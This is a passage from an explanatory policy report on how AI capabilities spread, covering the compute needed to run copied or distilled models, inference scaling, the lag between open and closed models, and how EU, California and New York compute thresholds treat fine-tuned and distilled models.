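The new American rule on renting chips abroad probably explains little of the missed November release date. It took effect only on 19 November, and data centres that were already renting out chips have 90 days to get licences. Reuters' source said that Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

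Lambert argued in Interconnects in February that it is easier to get into a banned interface than to smuggle chips. If so, a government that wants to slow Chinese developers would do better to restrict chips. The traffic since then supports him, as Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months despite losing thousands of accounts. The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that restricting outputs achieves more than he expected, but they do not refute his view, because safeguards can delay a company without stopping it.

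Anthropic favours both kinds of restriction and argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Developing a large model as a whole does require them, but the distillation stage uses a small share of the developer's compute.

To separate the effects of safeguards and chip controls, analysts could compare companies with different exposure to each. A developer that trains on chips in China does not need the overseas data centres covered by the November rule, so if it slowed down soon after American providers tightened their safeguards, the safeguards would be the more likely cause. If only the companies that rent chips abroad fell behind, and only after November, the rule would be the more likely cause. A company's internal records would be even more useful, since they could show whether its chips had sat idle for lack of training data or a shortage of chips had delayed training.

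American developers could also run an experiment without any Chinese company's cooperation. They could take several copies of one base model, train some on a stronger model's answers, and then give each copy a different amount of reinforcement learning. This would show how much extra compute a developer needs to replace the stronger model's answers. If it needs a lot, chip controls and safeguards against distillation will reinforce each other, because a company cut off from American models will also lack the chips to make up for the loss.

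## What it takes to run a copied model

Anyone who steals, downloads or distils a model gets a file of weights and needs chips to run it. The chips have to hold the weights in fast memory, read them repeatedly, and do the arithmetic for every token. Taking someone else's weights avoids the cost of training but doesn't reduce the hardware needed to run the model.

### The smallest set of chips that works

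A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs 1 terabyte of memory for its weights alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. In practice an operator would use 16, because 13 would leave little spare memory and these chips usually come in servers of eight.

The spare memory mainly holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Every conversation needs its own cache. For Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text. Thirteen chips would have 40 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for about 140 such conversations, while 16 would have 280 gigabytes, enough for about 1,000. The cache grows with the text, so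 at 128,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI uses to represent long tasks by AI agents, the 16 chips would have room for only 62 conversations.

Lower precision and newer chips both reduce the number of chips needed. The memory sizes for the two newer chips below come from Nvidia's published benchmark results.

| Chip | Memory | Minimum for a trillion parameters at 8 bits | Minimum at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
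| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 3 |
| B300 | 270 GB | 4 | 2 |

### How many people one set can serve

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips reread the weights from memory for each token. The speed of the second stage usually depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second.

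Operators make better use of each reading by batching, which means serving many users together. One pass through the weights can then produce a token for everybody in the batch. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can read 576 terabytes per second. Reading 500 gigabytes of weights takes the rack about 0.87 milliseconds. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's formulas give these theoretical speeds:

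| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

Serving a hundred users costs the operator hardly more than serving one. At about 870 users, the rack's arithmetic units are fully busy, and adding more users only divides the same output among more people. Longer prompts need more arithmetic, so with 25,000-token prompts the rack reaches this limit at 130 users.

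Real hardware runs slower than its rated specifications suggest. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

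The same corrections give a rough estimate of how fast the 16 H100s could run the model. Each is rated at 3.35 terabytes per second, so together they could in theory read 1 terabyte of weights in about 19 milliseconds. At 30% of the rated bandwidth, and with the caches of 500 users to read too, each step would take about 76 milliseconds, giving each user 13 tokens per second. Speculative decoding can speed this up: a small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple generation speed when bandwidth is the limit. That would give each user almost 40 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

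Sixteen older chips could therefore serve about 500 requests at once, which might be enough for several thousand customers, since few of them would be waiting for an answer at the same moment. If the chips rent for $3 an hour each, all sixteen cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year, which a small firm or a criminal group can afford. Renting them for one day would cost about $1,150.

### What a training cluster can produce

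A developer that finishes training has far more than 16 chips. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token and inference takes about 2, so the compute used to train a model of any size could later run it on about three times as many tokens. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could process 90 trillion tokens, or about 10 million per second. That is enough for about 300,000 simultaneous conversations at 35 tokens per second each.

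Actual output is lower, partly because the 3D tokens include the text that users send. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a ninth of the tokens are answers, which reduces the 90 trillion to 10 trillion. Operators can recover some of the lost output by storing the caches of prompts that users send repeatedly, such as a long document or a company's standard instructions.

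Long texts also raise the cost of each token. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a fuller formula for running a model with N active parameters:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

The second term covers attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the text before it. In a model with 32 billion active parameters, 60 layers and an attention width of 8,000, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the context reaches about 67,000 tokens. Developers do most pretraining on much shorter passages, so an agent working through a large body of code can use several times more computation per token than the model's training did.

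The figure of 3D also assumes that chips do as many operations per second in inference as in training. They often do fewer, because they wait for data from memory while generating answers and because operators keep spare chips for the busiest hours. Lower precision can raise the rate, since many chips compute faster with 4-bit numbers than with the 8-bit or 16-bit numbers common in training.

### One copy and millions of copies

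"Copy" can mean a set of weights loaded into memory or one of the many conversations that run simultaneously on a loaded set. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant the second when he estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it.

At 500 conversations per set, a million simultaneous copies would take 2,000 sets, or 32,000 H100s, and cost about $840 million a year at the same rental price. If every copy were an agent with 128,000 tokens of context, memory alone would raise the number of chips to about 260,000. A company running a service of this size needs large data centres, suppliers and a lot of electricity, all of which a government can find. These needs are much the same whether the company trained the model or stole it.

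The world's capacity to run models depends just as strongly on the length of each task. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens a model like Kimi K2.6 could produce running on all of the about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. The last column divides these estimates by 35 tokens per second.

| Input and output per request | World output per second | Simultaneous copies |
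|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the total was larger. The same computing power can run many more copies of a smaller model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, provided they run on models that need little compute.

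Demand is catching up with supply. Epoch AI expected the output of the world's chips, for a fixed model, to grow 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. It considered a shortage likely, especially for agents with long contexts. A shortage would favour whoever already has chips, because a newcomer with stolen weights would have to outbid established companies to rent them.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates capacity by a newer measure, how many AI agents' requests all the AI chips sold to date could handle at once. By this estimate, capacity grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while the chips' combined peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of this capacity but only half of the arithmetic speed, according to a Russian technology press report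 on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Blackwell chips have more memory, higher bandwidth and faster connections between chips than earlier models.

The estimate is for hardware running under ideal conditions. When Epoch AI tested GB300 chips on Kimi K3, their output was about half of what it had calculated. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Blackwell was an unusually large improvement over the previous generation. It calculates that one GB300 can do the inference work of eight H200s, but that Nvidia's next platform will be only about 2.2 times better than the GB300.

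### Spreading the work over sites and older chips

Pretraining is hard to divide between distant data centres because the chips must repeatedly synchronise their weights. Each group of chips processes different text and calculates its own changes to the weights, and the groups must combine these changes before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, every exchange involves about 2 terabytes, which would take 27 minutes over a line of 10 gigabits per second. A run that trains on 30 trillion tokens, with 60 million in each step, has 500,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take 25 years.

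Large developers can connect their sites with lines a thousand times faster, and researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often. A developer can therefore split a pretraining run across sites, but has to plan and pay for it.

Requests from different users are independent, so a company can serve one from Frankfurt and the next from Johor. Only text has to travel between the user and the data center, and a request with 9,000 tokens of input and output comes to about 36 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. The chips that hold one copy of the weights need fast connections to each other because every token passes through all of them, but 2,000 copies, each on 16 chips, can run in 2,000 different buildings.

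Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if more of the world's compute goes into running models, governments will learn less by watching the largest data centres, and many more companies will be able to supply what a user needs.

Inference can also run on a wider range of chips. In August 2026 the research company SemiAnalysis published a benchmark that runs models on AMD chips, several generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips and Nvidia's RTX Pro servers. Using older hardware costs more. Nvidia reports that, when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. This is a seller's figure for the conditions that best suit its new product, but Epoch AI also calculates that the gap is large. A company limited to H200s can offer the same model and quality of answers as its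 competitors, but it will pay more for the chips and electricity needed to produce each answer.

In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek therefore does not depend entirely on American chips to serve its users. However, "substantial" does not show what share of the traffic the chips handle, and a Flash model is smaller and easier to run than a flagship. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

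### Ord's argument that weights are losing value

The cost of running a model matters more when developers rely on inference scaling, which means getting better results from the same weights by spending more compute on each task. A model might write a much longer reasoning trace, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this makes stolen and open weights less valuable. He offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of spending compute:

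effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal compute on each task, the formula adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to the model's effective training compute. The model should perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and run normally. A law that classifies models by their training compute could therefore treat the two models differently despite their similar performance.

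The factor of 0.7 is a rough average based on earlier studies, in which ten times more inference improved results as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining (a factor between 0.5 and 1). With four orders of magnitude more inference, that range gives the equivalent of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining. Extra inference helps most in mathematics and programming, where the model or its user can check an answer, and it often stops helping after a few orders of magnitude.

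Ord argues that when a developer improves a model through more pretraining, it pays once and everyone who later gets the weights benefits for free, whereas improvements from inference must be paid for by every user on every task. If a model costs $100 million to train and a company would spend $300 million running it, stealing the weights saves a quarter of the total. If each task instead needs 100 times as much inference, the company would have to spend $30 billion to do the same work, and the theft would save only about 0.3%. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do only 1% as many tasks.

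The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. A user with little compute gains less from a free model that needs hours of reasoning on expensive chips than from one that answers equally well right away.

In October 2025 Ord published a revised version with a more cautious conclusion, that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of weights. He also added an important exception. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to a few questions, not a service for millions of people. That person can use 1,000 times the normal compute on each question, so inference scaling lets more models reach a dangerous level of performance. The change makes the argument much stronger, because Ord had originally treated an attacker too much like a company.

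### Moving the gains into cheaper models

Ord also recognised a way round the high running costs. A developer can use a lot of inference on hard problems, keep the good answers, and train a model to produce them with less inference. Whoever gets the new weights also benefits from the original inference.

The clearest demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its network could suggest a move immediately, but it played far better when it searched through thousands of continuations. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself with search, trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185 with search. Without search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Much of what it had learned through search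 was now in the weights, but search still added more than 2,000 rating points.

In October 2025 Ord noted that no developer had yet shown this repeated process working for language models. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a single round of distillation works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four models distilled from it. The memory figures here are for 8 bits per parameter.

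| Model | Active parameters | Memory for weights | AIME (school mathematics competition) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 685 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 32 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 14 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 7 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.5 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% |

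The 32B student does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. But the student needs a twentieth of the memory and fits on one H100 instead of nine. The 14B student fits on a good gaming card and loses only a few more points. Scores fall quickly below that size.

These student models use less compute per token, but they still write long reasoning traces. Epoch AI warns that small distilled models tend to be weak on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, and it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of abilities. Its overall guess is that distillation lets a developer come close to the best models with several times less compute. It guesses that the savings are much greater for narrow skills, and an attacker often needs only one of those.

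Evidence from 2026 supports Ord's exception more clearly than his main claim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them. Epoch AI's researchers gave the model these fixes in an isolated test environment and had it work out how to attack browsers that lacked them. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A web page it created could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat this with Google Chrome, though they thought a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

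At the rental price used above, $1,000 pays for 16 H100s for about 21 hours. A task that took 100 times as much inference would cost $100,000, which a state agency or a large criminal group could still pay. Neither chip prices nor a cap on cluster size would stop an attack like this.

The main claim fits users who need scale. Because agents with long contexts use so much capacity, a company with few chips gets much less out of Kimi K3's free weights than a company with many. But this disadvantage shrinks over time if prices keep falling. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. At a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, world inference capacity would also absorb a hundredfold increase in compute per task within about three years, although most of the new chips will belong to companies that already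 have plenty.

### Two effects of falling costs

Who can build a model from scratch also changes over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people and organisations can do it. The "performance effect" is that a given amount of money buys a better model each year, and those who spend the most get the best one.

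The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls because chips do more work per dollar and researchers find more efficient methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled about every two years, and in image recognition the compute needed for a given result has halved every nine months. Together these trends cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If they also held for language models, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $28 million after one year and about $2 million after three.

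Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and a small group with little money. The large investor is the first to train a model with a dangerous capability. By the time the medium-sized company can afford the same capability, the investor has found a more powerful one. The small group later reaches the first capability too, but the order of the three stays the same.

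Governments have two reasons to pay attention to the largest developers. Those developers are likely to discover a new danger first, and their better models may help to defend against attackers with weaker ones. The second reason is less reliable. A strong model can find and repair software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but a model that excels at biology may still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

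The model makes three assumptions: everyone's spending stays constant, everyone learns of efficiency improvements at the same time, and everyone uses only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Published weights narrow it, because Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that they let everyone else skip the cost of training. Someone who downloads the weights does not have to wait three years for that cost to fall from $100 million to $2 million.

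The leaders can also lose their advantage if performance stops mattering beyond some level. Once a model can do everything an attack requires, a better model gives the attacker no further advantage, and each fall in costs lets more people reach that level. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year.

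### How long it takes

Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others. Several groups now measure something similar for open-weight models by finding how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that the best open models have today.

| What the estimate compares | Delay | Published |
|---|---|---|
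| Open and closed models, general ability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open and closed models, cyber ability (UK) | 4–7 months | August 2026 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open and closed models, cyber ability (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that fit on consumer chips and the best models | a year or less | August 2025 |

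Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British estimate, which comes from the government's AI Security Institute. The other estimates are Epoch AI's. Its four-month figure is an average since January 2026, based on its index of general ability. The dates and the remaining estimates are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

General ability seems to spread faster than cyber ability, possibly because developers of open models concentrate on popular benchmarks. If so, the four-month figure overstates their models' real ability. For a government worried about attacks on software, the estimates of cyber ability are more relevant, and they put the critical period at about half a year.

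All of these delays start when a company releases a closed model. Leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full time from discovery to open weights is longer. A developer that warns the government as soon as it finds a dangerous ability can add the months before release to the time available to prepare.

The estimate for consumer hardware is the oldest, and it applies to smaller models rather than last year's largest ones. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights will not fit on any gaming card. Smaller models have improved enough, partly through distillation, to match the scores the best models had up to a year earlier. Users can run them without rented servers or a cloud account, so chip controls would have to cover ordinary computers to restrict this use.

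Wider access has not yet led to a visible rise in harm to ordinary people. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase between June and September 2026. But three months is a short time, and a survey of the public would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

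A delay measured in months also describes only what a single copy of a model can do. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Once a model's weights are public, both countries can run it, but if their chips are equally suited to inference, the United States can run about seven times as many copies. Having more copies matters a great deal for automating research or an economy, though very little for designing one pathogen.

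## Rules that apply when a model is created

To prevent harm that a single copy of a model can cause, a government has to act while one developer still controls the model. Most laws that attempt this set a training-compute threshold and give extra duties to developers who use more FLOP than that to train a model.

### The thresholds in 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the developer's resulting obligations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can change the threshold,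 and it can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. About 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024.

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which under recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. These additions can decide whether a borderline model reaches the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so another 3 × 10²³ would bring it to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Generating 3 trillion tokens of training text with a model of that size would alone use this much compute.

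California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

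New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new version copies most of California's law, including the threshold. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is also higher, at $3 million.

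Illinois passed a third law in July 2026, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

Congress may replace these state laws. A federal draft from June 2026 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Mondaq, *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). Its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would base a company's obligations on what its system can do (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill was still changing on 1 December. The latest version would override only state laws that are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

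### When a modified model counts as new

Developers often modify each other's models, so the law needs a rule for when the modifier takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also use compute for this. Under their indicative test, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure and the original model has systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold for such models, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

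If the original model was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of that is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, performing that many operations in 100 days would take about 11,600 chips. Reaching the fallback figure in the same time would take about 770. A modifier therefore faces a lower threshold when a large developer keeps its training compute secret.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower cutoff of 15%, which they derive from a scaling law. The law relates a model's test loss, its average error in predicting text, to its training compute C:

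loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

They estimate that results vary by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they look for a 2% fall in loss as clear evidence of improvement. Solving for the compute that multiplies the loss by 0.98 gives:

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

An extra 14.4% of compute is therefore enough, which the paper rounds up to 15%. Under the same scaling law, the Commission's threshold of one-third extra compute corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%.

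Both cutoffs separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute, from a disguised continuation of pretraining. This spares small companies and researchers a lot of paperwork. But test loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, and a model can gain a particular skill with very little training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned R1's style of reasoning with about 1/4,000 of its base model's pretraining compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods greatly improve performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Removing a model's refusals can take even less compute.

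### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The first version of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model whose own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition.

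The clause would mainly have affected large companies that distil their own models, because the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer". This meant a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled Claude for $6 million would have made a frontier model under the definition but had no duties under the Act.

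The definition's other terms also left gaps. It covered "supervised" techniques that train a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, so it excluded a student model as large as its teacher. A developer that used the teacher only to grade answers for reinforcement learning could also have argued that its method was not supervised.

The $5 million test depended on which stages of training counted as part of the "final training run". If a chip rents for $3 an hour, training a student with 50 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens of a teacher's text would cost about $200,000. Including the student's own pretraining on 30 trillion tokens would raise the total to about $15 million. A developer that counted only the distillation stage would have stayed far below the limit.

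Amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removed another useful provision. It would have required developers to describe how they tested, before release, whether someone could dangerously modify the model through fine-tuning, run it with more compute at inference or distill it into another frontier model. The current act requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk but doesn't list these tests.

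### Three models under the current rules

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and three companies use it. The first hosts an exact copy. The second fine-tunes a copy with 10²³ FLOP. The third pretrains its own 50-billion-parameter model and then trains it on 400 billion tokens of the published model's answers.

| Company's model | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
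| Exact copy | No new provider in most cases | No duties for the host |
| Fine-tuned copy | No new provider, since 10²³ is far below a third | Probably no duties for the fine-tuner |
| Distilled student | Below the presumption, at about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below the threshold by a factor of ten |

When a model is copied exactly, the original developer keeps its duties in New York, California and the EU. In New York, a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California uses the same definition. The EU guidelines make an exception when the original developer has excluded the European market. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties.

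Under the current laws of New York and California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, which may happen months after the thief starts running the model. The first version of New York's law treated theft as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

**The fine-tuned copy.** California and New York count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the second company's model exceeds 10²⁶ operations. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and this company has used less than a thousandth of it. The better reading is that the company has no duties, though the wording leaves some doubt. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

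California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a category of "covered model derivatives" that included unmodified copies and lightly fine-tuned ones. It would have treated a derivative as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

The student's pretraining and distillation together take about 9.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU also counts the compute the teacher uses to write the 400 billion tokens. For a teacher with 150 billion active parameters, this adds 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 9.24 × 10²⁴. The student is therefore about 8% below the EU's threshold, even though its teacher was trained with 15 times the threshold amount. The Commission could still designate the student, but California and New York would need new legislation to cover it.

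A large developer can also distil a model that it never releases. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher that is trained above the threshold and kept inside the company, while its student stays below the threshold and is sold. SB 53 partly covers this, because its duties begin with training. A large developer has to send the state a summary of the risks from using the teacher internally, normally every three months, but it does not have to publish a report when it releases the student.

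### Whether compute is still a good measure

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that thresholds do not account for many techniques that improve a model without adding to its training compute. Her wider objection, as Ansari summarises it, is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that capability also depends on how people use a model. Toby Ord's work on inference scaling supports her argument, since extra compute at the time of use can replace some training compute.

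Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, warned that the threshold encourages companies to keep their models below it without making the models any less dangerous.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), value compute because regulators can quantify it, developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Developers can't use tests of a finished model to learn, before training begins, whether they will have legal duties. Pistillo and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny, such as capability evaluations, and want governments to update the threshold.

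This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP loses only some time and money if evaluations find nothing dangerous. It works badly against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody has to evaluate a model below the threshold.

The second kind of error has become more likely now that models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly match the leading models with far less training compute than California's threshold. The California legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, with a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

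A threshold is still an easy way to identify the companies most likely to discover a new danger, but regulators also need a power like the Commission's to single out smaller models based on other evidence.

### Proposals for a fuller count

Governments could keep the thresholds and count more of the compute behind a model. Pistillo and Villalobos offer two methods for distillation. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. Or it could assume that distillation cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and raise the student's total to match.

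The first method would cover the 50-billion-parameter student, but also a tiny model distilled from the same teacher to summarise emails. The regulator would have to know that distillation took place and how much compute the teacher used. An outside distiller often doesn't know the teacher's compute and has good reason to hide the distillation.

The tenfold adjustment is simpler but rests on mixed evidence. Some of the examples behind it compare the sizes of the teacher and student models rather than their training compute. The savings range from 60% in one experiment to a factor of 50 in another. In reinforcement learning, reusing an earlier model cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match that model, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it. A single multiplier would overstate compute for some students and understate it for others.

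*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute that a developer uses on a project, including the training of its own teacher models. A developer could then no longer lower its total by keeping a teacher model secret. If it queried another company's closed model, it would estimate the compute used for those queries. Open models and free data would be exempt, because how they were made is often poorly documented and because anyone can use them.

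Counting the queries would add 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to the student's total, only about 1.3%. Counting the teacher's training would add 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and put the student above every threshold. But if a thousand companies distil the same teacher, it makes little sense to count the teacher's whole training run towards each company's total, and there is no obvious way to divide it among them.

The exemption for open models creates a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. They leave open how to treat a company that further trains another developer's very capable open model.

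They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. A developer can spend a lot on human-written training data without using any compute, or generate data cheaply using a lot of compute. The first RAISE Act applied only to models that exceeded both limits, so a developer could avoid the rules by staying below one of them.

Inference compute is harder to count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They want regulators to take this into account.

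Users choose how much inference to buy for each task, long after training ends. If a compute threshold counted inference, the same weights could fall below it for a customer who wants quick answers and above it for one who runs the model overnight. If regulators instead classified each model by the most compute anyone might use with it, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could count as one trained with 10²⁶, and the threshold would be much less useful as a filter.

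By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 directs it to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Neither teacher compute nor future inference fits those criteria well. It would be more practical to keep a simple compute count for choosing which models to examine, then test those models with a large inference budget and after fine-tuning.

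### Protections that travel with the weights

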